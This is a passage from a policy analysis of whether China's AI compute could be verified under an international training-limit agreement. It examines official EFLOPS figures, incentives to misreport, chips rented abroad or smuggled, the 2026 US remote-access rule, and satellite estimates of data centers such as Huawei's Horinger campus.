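On the third reading, the domestic control that worries critics of the Chinese state would also let Beijing carry out its side of an international agreement to limit AI training. A government can keep such an agreement only if it can make its own companies comply. To do that, it has to know who has the chips, get records of large training runs and be able to stop a run that breaks the rules. China has parts of all three. It registers data centers, Shanghai already collects job logs from subsidized users, and the state could stop a run by cutting the power.

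This is a good argument that China could enforce a limit, but not that it built the network to do so. The same control would also help Beijing break an agreement, because a government that can direct chips to approved users can also direct them to a secret project and order the company and local authorities to keep quiet. Better evidence for the third reading would be a Chinese rule requiring advance notice of large training runs, including those on privately owned chips, with penalties for developers that didn't comply. A trial in which foreign experts checked some of the records would show that Beijing meant the system for more than domestic use.

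The main official accounts of the network's purpose don't mention international verification. MIIT's 2023 action plan treats compute as a productive force that serves society, and People's Daily describes the network as a way to match supply with demand. Chongqing's plan has a section on international cooperation, but its aims are commercial. The city wants to process foreign data in China and Chinese data abroad, and to open a computing route from Central Asia through Xinjiang and Chongqing to Southeast Asia. A less prominent or unpublished document could give the network a role in verification, but there is no public sign that Beijing has planned one.

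## How far can China's official compute figures be trusted?

The AI compute totals that China has published since 2025 are probably right to within a factor of about two. That is good enough for rough comparisons between countries but not for a declaration of China's compute. An error of only 10 percent in the June 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS would equal about 220,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. Totals from before 2025 can't be compared directly with later ones because officials changed how they count.

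### Eight times as much in three months

The main national figures, in EFLOPS, come from MIIT and the National Data Administration:

| Date | All compute | Intelligent compute | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 230 | | FP32 |
| June 2024 | 246 | 76 | Probably FP32 |
| End of 2024 | 280 | 90 | Probably FP32 |
| March 2025 | | 748 | Probably FP16 |
| June 2025 | | 788 | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | | 1,590 | FP16 |
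| March 2026 | | 1,882 | FP16 |
| June 2026 | | 2,185 | FP16 |

The 2023 total appears in *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a computing power index by CAICT, MIIT's research institute. Liu (2024) reports the June 2024 figures in *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速*, and the Fujian government (2025) gives those for the end of 2024.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, China's intelligent compute apparently rose from 90 to 748 EFLOPS. China would have had to install the equivalent of 665,000 H100s in those three months, and then only 40,000 in the next three. Reported compute was growing by about 9 percent a quarter before the jump and grew by 5 percent in the quarter after it. At those rates, real growth explains very little of the increase, and a change in how compute was counted must account for the remaining factor of 7.6 to 7.9.

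Differences in numerical precision could explain all of the gap, or much less of it. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at FP16 but only 67 trillion in ordinary FP32, about a fifteenth as many. It also has a mode that rounds 32-bit numbers and runs at half the FP16 speed. Reporting a total in FP16 instead of FP32 could therefore multiply it by anything from two to about fifteen, depending on the chips and the mode.

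Coverage may have changed as well. CAICT's index gives two FP32 totals for the end of 2023. MIIT's total is 230 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure, such as data centers, and CAICT's own estimate is 435 EFLOPS for all the servers and supercomputers in the country. Intelligent compute accounts for 289 EFLOPS of CAICT's estimate, almost four times the 76 EFLOPS that officials reported six months later. If the new series adopted the wider coverage and the change of precision only doubled the result, the two changes together would also give a factor of about 7.6. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

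Reports sometimes mix the two series. *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) describes the 748 EFLOPS as 35 percent of China's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,100 EFLOPS, more than seven times the figure for three months earlier. The 35 percent probably came from the old series, where the share had been 32 percent in December. If so, the same capacity would be roughly 100 EFLOPS under the old method, compared with 748 under the new one.

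The new figure looks like the better guide to AI capacity. The market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated China's intelligent compute at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, which is close to the new series and about eight times the official figure for that year.

### Counting shipments

CAICT's own estimates don't come from inspecting data centers. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) adds up six years of sales, on the assumption that a server lasts about that long:

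AI compute = sum over six years of (AI chips shipped that year × their average speed)

The later index does the same with AI servers instead of chips. It counts servers that are still in a warehouse but not those in their seventh year of use. It also leaves out chips that reached China without appearing in the sales data.

The method is also a weak guide to where equipment is located. It puts 91 percent of the country's equipment capacity in eastern China, but it distributes capacity among provinces according to the equipment market. A server that a Beijing company bought for a data center in Inner Mongolia may therefore count as Beijing's, and an inspector using the figures would look for it in the wrong province.

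CAICT's comparisons with the United States show how unstable such estimates can be. CAICT estimated that China had 52 percent of the world's intelligent compute in 2020 and the United States had 19 percent. Its 2023 estimates were 33 percent for China and 43 percent for the United States. Together with CAICT's world totals, these shares imply that American AI compute grew about 18-fold in three years while China's grew fivefold. American companies bought very large numbers of chips in that period, but the switch from counting chips to counting servers may also have affected the result.

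Numerical precision varies even within the index. All compute is converted to FP32 for the national total, but the provincial scores use FP16 for AI servers, FP32 for ordinary servers and FP64 for supercomputers.

### How large are the hubs?

People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power in early 2025, 80.8 percent of it intelligent. That makes about 174 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, nearly twice the official national total from three months earlier. The figure fits better with the new series, where it would be 23 percent of the 748 EFLOPS total.

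But by March 2026 the hubs' share of China's AI compute had supposedly risen to more than 80 percent. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the national total. If both shares describe the same places, the hubs' compute must have grown more than eightfold in a year while the rest of China lost a third of its own.

The most likely explanation is that officials used different boundaries for the hubs. In mid-2024 the hubs had about 1.95 million of the country's 8.3 million standard racks, which is also 23 percent. The smaller figures may cover only the ten clusters, while the 80 percent figure may cover the whole regions around them, including Beijing and Shanghai. Shanghai alone had 100 EFLOPS of intelligent compute by July 2025, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of how AI data centers are used. The hub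 total of 174 EFLOPS is unlikely to include all of that.

### Did AI compute really almost triple?

The reported growth of 177 percent between June 2025 and June 2026 is at least consistent with the published totals. Dividing the 2026 total of 2,185 EFLOPS by 2.77 gives 789, and Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) quotes an MIIT vice minister giving 788 for the earlier date. The match also means that officials hadn't revised the 2025 figure, so any older data center they found in the meantime would count as growth.

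Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025, when the total rose by 802 EFLOPS, or about 400 a quarter, compared with 40 in the second quarter. China Mobile's cards in Hohhot average 335 trillion operations per second, and it would take 2.4 million cards of that speed to supply 802 EFLOPS. CAICT cites IDC's estimate that China bought about 2.7 million AI accelerator cards in all of 2024, so deliveries would have had to run at almost twice the 2024 rate, or faster if many of the cards were less powerful.

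Growth that fast is possible. The number of standard racks also rose, from 10.85 million in June to 13.73 million in December, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The new racks could hold 7.2 gigawatts of equipment, far more than the new chips would need. But wider statistical coverage would also raise both the compute and rack counts, and the jump followed the national census of April 2025 and the connection of the first provincial monitoring platforms in August. Better counting therefore probably explains some of the 177 percent increase.

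An outside forecast also provides weak evidence that the official figure is too high. Early in 2025, IDC (2025) expected China to have 1,037 EFLOPS of intelligent compute that year. The official figure was 53 percent higher. But IDC may have underestimated growth, as it had already raised its forecast once.

Adding up provincial figures would be another way to check the national total, but few provinces publish comparable ones. Jiangsu had 65.5 EFLOPS of intelligent compute at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). To reach the national total of 1,590 EFLOPS, China's 31 provincial-level regions would need to average 51, nearly four-fifths of the figure for Jiangsu, a leading province. A few places with very large capacity, such as Qingyang with 110 EFLOPS of computing power, could raise the average. Jiangsu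 may also have calculated its figure at a different numerical precision from the national one.

### Two million H100s?

Dividing the June 2026 total by 0.989 PFLOPS gives about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. China has far more AI chips than that, because most of them are slower than an H100:

| Chip | FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents per million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,000,000 |
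| Average card at China Mobile's Hohhot center | 335 | 340,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 312 | 315,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 150,000 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H20 to sell in China under successive American export controls. If all of China's AI chips matched the Hohhot average, reaching 2,185 EFLOPS would take 6.5 million of them. An inspector who expected 2.2 million chips and found 6.5 million might suspect fraud even if the declaration was correct.

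The research group Epoch AI has made an independent estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. China's total would be higher if some of the named owners are Chinese.

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the Chinese number can't include every AI card in China, since buyers there took 2.7 million in 2024 alone. Epoch AI must have either left out many weaker cards or measured in H100-equivalents. The unit makes a large difference:

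- If the 1.12 million are H100-equivalents, the official total for the end of 2025, about 1.6 million, is 44 percent higher.
- If they are physical cards of the Hohhot average, they amount to only 380,000 H100-equivalents, and the official total is more than four times as high.

H100-equivalents seem more likely. A gap of 44 percent would then be unsurprising, because the two counts probably differ in date and in which older or weaker chips they include. But that gap is still about 490,000 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's estimate can support the general size of the Chinese total but cannot show whether a large cluster is missing.

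Advertised speeds could also inflate the official count. Nvidia publishes a second FP16 figure for the H100, about twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. If data centers reported such figures, 2,185 EFLOPS would correspond to only 1.1 million H100s. It is unclear whether any do. A declaration could avoid the problem by listing chip models and leaving the conversion to inspectors.

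### Empty racks, idle chips and unfinished buildings

Chinese data centers often have unused racks. 经济日报's *互联互通推动算力随需获取* (June 2025) put average rack occupancy at about 60 percent. Zhao Gang, who heads a research institute, told the newspaper that many places had started projects and some had more supply than demand.

The national rack totals cover all racks, including empty ones, in data centers that have opened. If occupancy was still 60 percent in June 2026, about 6 million of the 15.56 million racks were empty, and the installed equipment could draw about 23 gigawatts, instead of the 39 it could draw if every rack were full. Empty racks shouldn't affect the EFLOPS total, which depends on chips.

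The official capacity figures include idle chips, and there may be many of them. The computer scientist Li Guojie, in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战*, puts utilization at only 10 to 15 percent in centers that mainly serve businesses. A declaration under a compute agreement should still include idle chips in full, because their owners can start using them at any time. Low utilization therefore doesn't make the capacity figures too high for that purpose.

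Counting unfinished centers is a more serious source of error. Shenzhen's 62 EFLOPS in March 2025 included capacity still under construction. Liu reports that by June 2024 China had more than 250 AI computing centers built or under construction. CAICT counted only 60 completed ones at the end of 2023, though it excluded those with fewer than 500 AI cards. If a local government reports planned chips as existing ones and the national statisticians don't notice, the national total will be too high until the center is finished, or permanently if the owner abandons it.

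Officials have responded to idle capacity mainly by trying to improve planning and find more users. In its November 2025 study, CAICT wrote that the use of AI data centers varied widely and that those built by local governments and state investment companies needed to become more useful. It urged governments to prevent a rush of duplicate projects and gave examples of success, including a center in Ningbo that had used more than 80 percent of its capacity since opening in 2023. By April 2026, MIIT was promising "orderly, demand-driven" construction, Xinhua Daily Telegraph reported.

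According to China Daily, CAICT's He Baohong told the September 2026 computing conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether anyone could use them. That shift may change which figures are least reliable. If local officials get credit for busy data centers instead of large ones, they will have more reason to exaggerate utilization and less reason to exaggerate capacity.

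### Who gains from a wrong number?

Many of the people who report compute benefit from a high figure. MIIT's 2023 action plan set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35 percent of it intelligent computing. CAICT ranks the provinces partly by computing capacity, and Jiangsu's government advertises its second place in a national index. In Inner Mongolia, a project that exceeds 10,000 PFLOPS can qualify for an allotment of renewable energy, so a company with 9,500 PFLOPS would have a reason to overstate its capacity.

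Other incentives push the figures down. A company with foreign chips it shouldn't have may omit or mislabel them, and a small operator may want to stay below the threshold for registration or energy inspections. These omissions are harder for inspectors to find than exaggerations.

An agreement would reverse some of these incentives:

| Who reports | Incentive today | Incentive under a limit on AI compute |
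|---|---|---|
| Local government | Overstate, to meet targets and rise in rankings | Understate, to protect local data centers |
| Data center seeking subsidies | Overstate capacity or use | Understate, if large sites face more inspections |
| Owner of forbidden foreign chips | Leave them out | Leave them out |
| Central government | Overstate, to show progress | Depends on how the limit works |

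If an agreement froze each country's compute at the level it first declared, China could gain by declaring more than it had. For example, if it declared 2.2 million H100-equivalents but had only 1.5 million, it could add 700,000 without breaking the agreement. If the agreement instead set the same fixed ceiling for both countries, China would gain by declaring less than it had. Inspectors would therefore need to look for declared chips that don't exist under a freeze, and for hidden chips under a shared ceiling.

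It is unclear whether Beijing has punished anyone for false compute figures or publicly corrected a total. MIIT ordered data quality checks in 2026, which suggests that it expected errors, and automatic monitoring should make some of them harder to hide. CCPIT reports that the National Data Administration's test platform monitored 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. The government therefore has much of the site-level data that an audit would need.

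The same platform could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, about 7 percent of the country's AI compute at the time. Exaggerating this part of the total is riskier, because a customer's job would fail if the chips didn't exist. For the other 93 percent, the audit would have to rely on readings, records and visits.

The published totals are too rough for verification but could still be useful in negotiations. If China declared 1 million H100-equivalents after years of announcing much larger figures, American negotiators could ask about the difference. Chinese officials might answer that the old totals were exaggerated, but they would then have to explain which data centers had inflated their figures and by how much.

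## How much Chinese AI compute lies outside the network?

In the summer of 2026, about a third of the AI capacity inside China was not connected to the test platform in Shenzhen. Chinese companies also rent roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, where the national platforms don't reach. These overseas chips matter especially for an agreement because several leading Chinese developers reportedly train their newest models on them.

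### Four meanings of "outside"

A data center can be outside the network in at least four ways:

| Meaning of "outside" | AI capacity (H100-equivalents) | Effect on a declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Not in one of the eight hubs | Up to 380,000 (March 2026) | Inspectors have more places to visit |
| Not connected to the test platform | At least 740,000 (summer 2026) | Beijing needs other records |
| Monitored, but not open to state scheduling | About 1.3 million (early 2026) | Little, since a declaration needs data, not control |
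| Unknown to the civilian authorities | No reliable estimate | Beijing can't declare it |

The first three estimates are calculated from official totals, so they share the weaknesses of those totals. The first is what remains after subtracting the hubs' share of more than 80 percent. The third is the capacity that the platform monitored in March 2026, minus the 110 EFLOPS it could schedule three months earlier. The rows also overlap, because a cluster in a province without a hub may also be unconnected.

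The last row matters most for completeness. Beijing can declare a private cluster that it has no power to schedule, but it can't declare one it has never heard of.

### Where the chips come from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute by adding up the chips that Chinese companies have made, bought, smuggled and rented:

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
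|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk article started from the work that Chinese AI companies do and also arrived at 2.8 million. Its author calls this method less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

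The first three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, or 1.4 million without the smuggled chips. The official total for the end of 2025 is about 1.6 million. It might include all the smuggled chips or none of them, because the legal chips alone could amount to anything from about 1 million to 1.7 million.

### Companies that build for themselves

No public count divides these chips among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups all companies based in China together. It also counts chips by owner, not user, so a developer that rents its compute would hardly appear even if Epoch AI split the group by company.

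Spending gives a rough idea of the scale. 中国证券报 reports that Tencent's capital investment was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 16 percent more than a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would total about 128 billion yuan, compared with 79.2 billion in 2025. The money also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, so it can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

Almost half of the legally imported capacity consists of Nvidia's H20s. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers got 1.5 million of them before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies that placed large orders for Nvidia chips. TechIntelPro reports that the research firm Omdia found these three mainly used their H20s for their own projects,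 such as training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large model, and did not offer them to cloud customers.

Vouchers and interconnection identifiers don't cover chips that a company keeps for itself, but the registration rule does. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A private cluster of 2,000 H100s could do that in six weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. It would fill about 1,000 standard racks, ten times the registration threshold, so it should be on MIIT's register even if it isn't connected to any platform.

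Alibaba also designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, which has sold an estimated 470,000. They are slow, so ChinaTalk counts them as only 70,500 H100-equivalents. The estimate doesn't show how many Alibaba uses itself.

### Public centers and telecom operators

The typical center in Chinese announcements is much smaller than the clusters frontier developers want. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American business intelligence company Strider and the technology competition think tank SCSP, identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers announced by March 2025, of which 106 were in operation. The 94 whose capacity was known had about 350 EFLOPS in total, an average of 3.7 EFLOPS each, or roughly 3,800 H100-equivalents.

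An average center running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about eight days to perform 10²⁴ operations, but more than two years to perform 10²⁶. Almost any of these centers would matter under the strict draft treaty, while an agreement that covered only the largest training runs would make an average center relevant only if a developer could combine it with others.

The 350 EFLOPS is also less than half of the 748 EFLOPS of intelligent compute that officials reported for March 2025. Much of the rest was probably in private clusters, which companies have less reason to announce. The comparison is rough because Strider and SCSP couldn't always determine the numerical precision. They also counted the full planned capacity of centers that had only partly opened, which would make the true share smaller.

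Of the 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers identified as linked to these centers, 228 were companies, 77 were government bodies (mostly local) and 13 were universities or research institutes. Some of the companies, including the telecom operators, are state-owned.

Beijing is more likely to know about the operators' capacity than about anyone else's. China Mobile's center in Hohhot has about 6,800 H100-equivalents, almost twice the average in Strider and SCSP's data, but it would still need more than a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

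### Military and classified users

Strider and SCSP also examined the 228 firms and their parent companies, 856 organizations in total, and found that 88 had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American restrictions. A tie can be as slight as being a registered military supplier, so the number doesn't measure how much compute the military uses.

Some military work may run in civilian centers. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, a general-purpose facility that two state-owned companies set up with Huawei, advertises "smart military" services that include drone development and image analysis for combat. The advertising doesn't prove that the military is a customer. If it is, inspectors could find the building on a civilian register, but China would probably refuse to let them see the work.

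The military's own data centers probably don't report to civilian ministries, and there is no good public estimate of their capacity. It can't be inferred from the official totals either, because even a secret cluster of 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, would be less than 1 percent of the June 2026 figure.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling depend heavily on the few cases that become public. For 2024, ChinaTalk uses a median estimate of 140,000 chips, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000, from the American think tank CNAS. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran a simulation with 200,000 random combinations of plausible values, which first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate rose 30 percent, to 312,000, after news broke of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

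Owners of smuggled chips have good reasons to keep them off a register. If an entry leaked, the United States could sanction the owner. A state-funded data center might also be violating China's reported order to use only domestic chips.

But the Chinese authorities may know about smuggled chips. Smuggling them broke American export law, which Chinese regulators have little reason to enforce, and the 2025 census apparently didn't ask companies how they had bought their foreign chips. A company might therefore report them to Beijing, trusting the secrecy clause to keep the information from Washington. An international declaration would remove that protection, so chips listed on the domestic register could be missing from the version China showed to others.

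It's also unclear how many smuggled chips work together in large clusters. Nvidia wouldn't repair such a cluster, and according to ChinaTalk, it's an open question how well other engineers could.

### Chips abroad

Chinese companies can own or rent chips abroad. Since November 2023 the United States has required a license to export advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A May 2025 change in American enforcement policy left an opening for such exports, which the Commerce Department closed a year later. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centers could keep using the chips they already had, and that nobody outside the trade knew how many had been shipped during that year.

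Renting was simpler because it was legal. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several cases:

- Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s.
- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 chips of the same generation in Indonesia.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

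ChinaTalk counts one B200 as 2.5 H100s. At that rate, Tencent's deal alone covers the equivalent of 37,500 H100s, more than half the compute that Jiangsu province reported for the end of 2025.

Tan considers INF Tech's 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model, though enough to adapt an existing one. That is reasonable for the largest models, since the chips would need about a year and a half to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. But they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five days.

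ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents for all rented compute is its largest figure and its weakest. The simulation gives each known project a range, then adds an allowance for undiscovered projects. The most important known project is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would answer.

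China's domestic registers cover buildings in China, so they would miss this capacity even if every company obeyed the rules. An agreement could have the same gap if each state declared only the chips on its own territory, because Malaysia would have to declare the Johor cluster and might not be a party. In that case, China would have to declare what its companies use abroad, or the United States would have to declare how its chips are used there.

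### The American rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, the United States began to restrict this rental market. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to a data center that they know will supply a "significant" amount of compute to a company headquartered in China. The same applies if a foreign data center takes on such customers later. Officials review applications case by case.

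"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 at FP16, that is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Data centers that work as a linked system count together, so a Chinese customer can't avoid the rule by renting 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

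The rule lets data centers keep serving existing customers for 90 days, until mid-February 2027, by which time they must get a license or "face future export restrictions". Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license now, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in the United States.

Two gaps could leave Chinese companies with some of this compute. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products users see, are exempt. ByteDance could therefore keep chips abroad to run its video feeds, and an American regulator would have to make sure it didn't also train language models on them. Enforcing an AI agreement would involve the same difficulty of telling training from other work.

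The other gap is inside the United States. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it may not cover chips that were never exported. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones.

The first effects appeared within days. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October, and the price had fallen 7 percent by November 24, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) reports that Asian data centers began looking for American customers. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

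### Will the demand move back to China?

The demand may return to China, but the rented chips will stay abroad because their owners can find other customers. Chinese companies would have to replace them with chips at home. Huawei's 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so replacing 1.03 million H100-equivalents would take more than 1.3 million 910Cs, twice as many as ChinaTalk estimates China has acquired so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

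Imports could fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, the United States has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s by November, but they might order more if they lost their overseas compute. That loss would also make smuggling more profitable.

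If the demand moves home, Beijing will find it easier to make a complete declaration, since more of its companies' compute will be in buildings that must register. But Washington may find that declaration harder to check. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreign customers, and the new rule requires data centers to find out who owns the companies they serve. License applications could also give the United States something like a partial register of Chinese compute abroad. It would have to rely on China's cooperation or on spying to learn about chips in Gansu or Inner Mongolia.

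### Where do Chinese companies train their best models?

At least some of the leading Chinese companies used computing capacity in Southeast Asia in 2025 and 2026. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in data centers in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and that this shift accelerated after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. The companies leased the capacity from non-Chinese operators.

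Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, also rents compute for training and prefers foreign providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more. That suggests Moonshot does much of its training abroad and has no equally good alternative in China. The same report says the American rule could push a flagship model from its rival Z.AI into 2027, although stronger protections against copying American models' answers have also delayed the model.

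ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use overseas chips for large-scale training, because of the delay over long distances. This objection seems weak, since the distance to Beijing hardly matters if a developer copies its data to Malaysia and trains the model entirely within one data center there. The delay would matter if half of the chips used for the training run were in China.

The evidence for training abroad comes mostly from anonymous sources and covers only a few companies. Others train at least partly in China. Tencent used its H20s for Hunyuan-Large. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, whose sample includes DeepSeek, found that Chinese developers still rely on Nvidia chips but are exploring domestic ones. It doesn't show where those chips are.

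Even so, the known cases all involve private or rented clusters, and none involves a small public center. A register limited to public centers would therefore miss most of the training that an agreement on frontier models would cover.

Public centers could become more important if developers learned to combine them. About 26 average-sized centers would match the computing power of a cluster of 100,000 H100s. Fang Lei, whose company sells compute, told China Securities Journal (中国证券报) that linking scattered sites can support large-scale training, and that developers can already use his company's chips together with another supplier's. He says a fast network line between Jinan and Beijing now rents for 200,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, and may have cost more than a million two years ago.

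Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, was more cautious in the same newspaper in June 2026. He said a computing network was important when chips were scarce, but much more complex than outsiders imagined. Scheduling work across clusters with different kinds of chips was especially hard, he said, and moving data from the south to chips in the north wasted resources. Xia Lixue, whose company makes software for mixed chips, counts more than ten kinds of chips in Chinese AI centers, with incompatible software. For now, these problems make 26 average centers a poor substitute for one large cluster.

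### Does monitoring reach the large private companies?

MIIT's order of January 2026 could close much of the domestic gap, since it requires automatic monitoring of "key computing companies" as well as provinces. 环球网's report on the order doesn't name the companies. The order refers to all their computing resources, not only capacity for sale, and MIIT expects them to use the monitoring results to adjust their own data centers. That wording fits a broad reading of the term, under which MIIT would also see a cluster that ByteDance keeps for itself. If the term means only companies that sell compute, such a cluster might stay outside.

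Many of these clusters are already in a hub. China Daily reports that by mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, where they had invested more than 200 billion yuan. A privately owned data center can therefore be in an expected place and known to local officials.

Neither the order nor the investment total shows whether a particular company sends readings for all its chips. It would help if MIIT published the names of the key companies and the capacity each has connected. American analysts could then compare those figures with chip sales and company accounts. The comparison would still leave out the servers that Alibaba and ByteDance rent in Malaysia.

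## Could outsiders find data centers that China did not declare?

Outsiders can probably find most of China's very large AI data centers from satellite images and public documents. They are much less likely to find small ones. Electricity records could reveal some of the small ones, but Chinese state companies hold those records.

### What satellites show at Horinger

One of China's largest AI data centers is a Huawei campus in the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate for Epoch AI that about 81,000 H100-equivalents are running there. They reached that number in four steps:

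1. They bought detailed satellite images of the campus. Its three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but the northern ones have few cooling towers. AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so the northern buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips.
2. They measured the cooling equipment on the four finished buildings in the other two zones and calculated how much computing equipment it could cool.
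3. They looked for signs that the buildings were operating, such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear in the images when the blades are turning. Three of the four buildings showed such signs.
4. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

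The second step uses a simple formula, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The result for the four buildings was 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only 170 megawatts as in use. Servers reportedly fill about 76 percent of the racks in the area, which reduces the 286 megawatts to about 217, and the fourth building has not opened yet.

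Public documents also helped. Huawei's material describes servers designed for training and running large models. A local government notice showed that the fourth building completed an important step toward opening in September 2026, so Epoch AI expects it to start operating in December.

### How exact is the estimate?

The 90 percent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images therefore couldn't disprove a declaration of either 40,000 or 140,000, and inspectors would still have to count the chips. The difference of 100,000 is enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, at 40 percent of peak speed.

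The power estimate is the more reliable part. Epoch AI compared its cooling model with other evidence for several data centers, and its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the reference values. The model is probably somewhat less accurate than this suggests, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same data. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, such a mistake initially led to an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts.

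Estimating compute from power is harder, because satellite images don't show the chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a data center in Hebei province with almost exactly the same power as Horinger but less than half the compute, because it probably uses Nvidia's slower H20s. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another large site in Inner Mongolia. The table compares all three with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the most compute of any data center that Epoch AI knows of.

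| Site | IT power in use (megawatts) | Main chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Huawei 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | Huawei 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | Nvidia | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |

Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. The American site has more than five times the power and gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt.

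Satellites also can't show who owns or uses the chips. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips at the VNET site but labels both guesses "speculative".

### Finding a site is harder than measuring it

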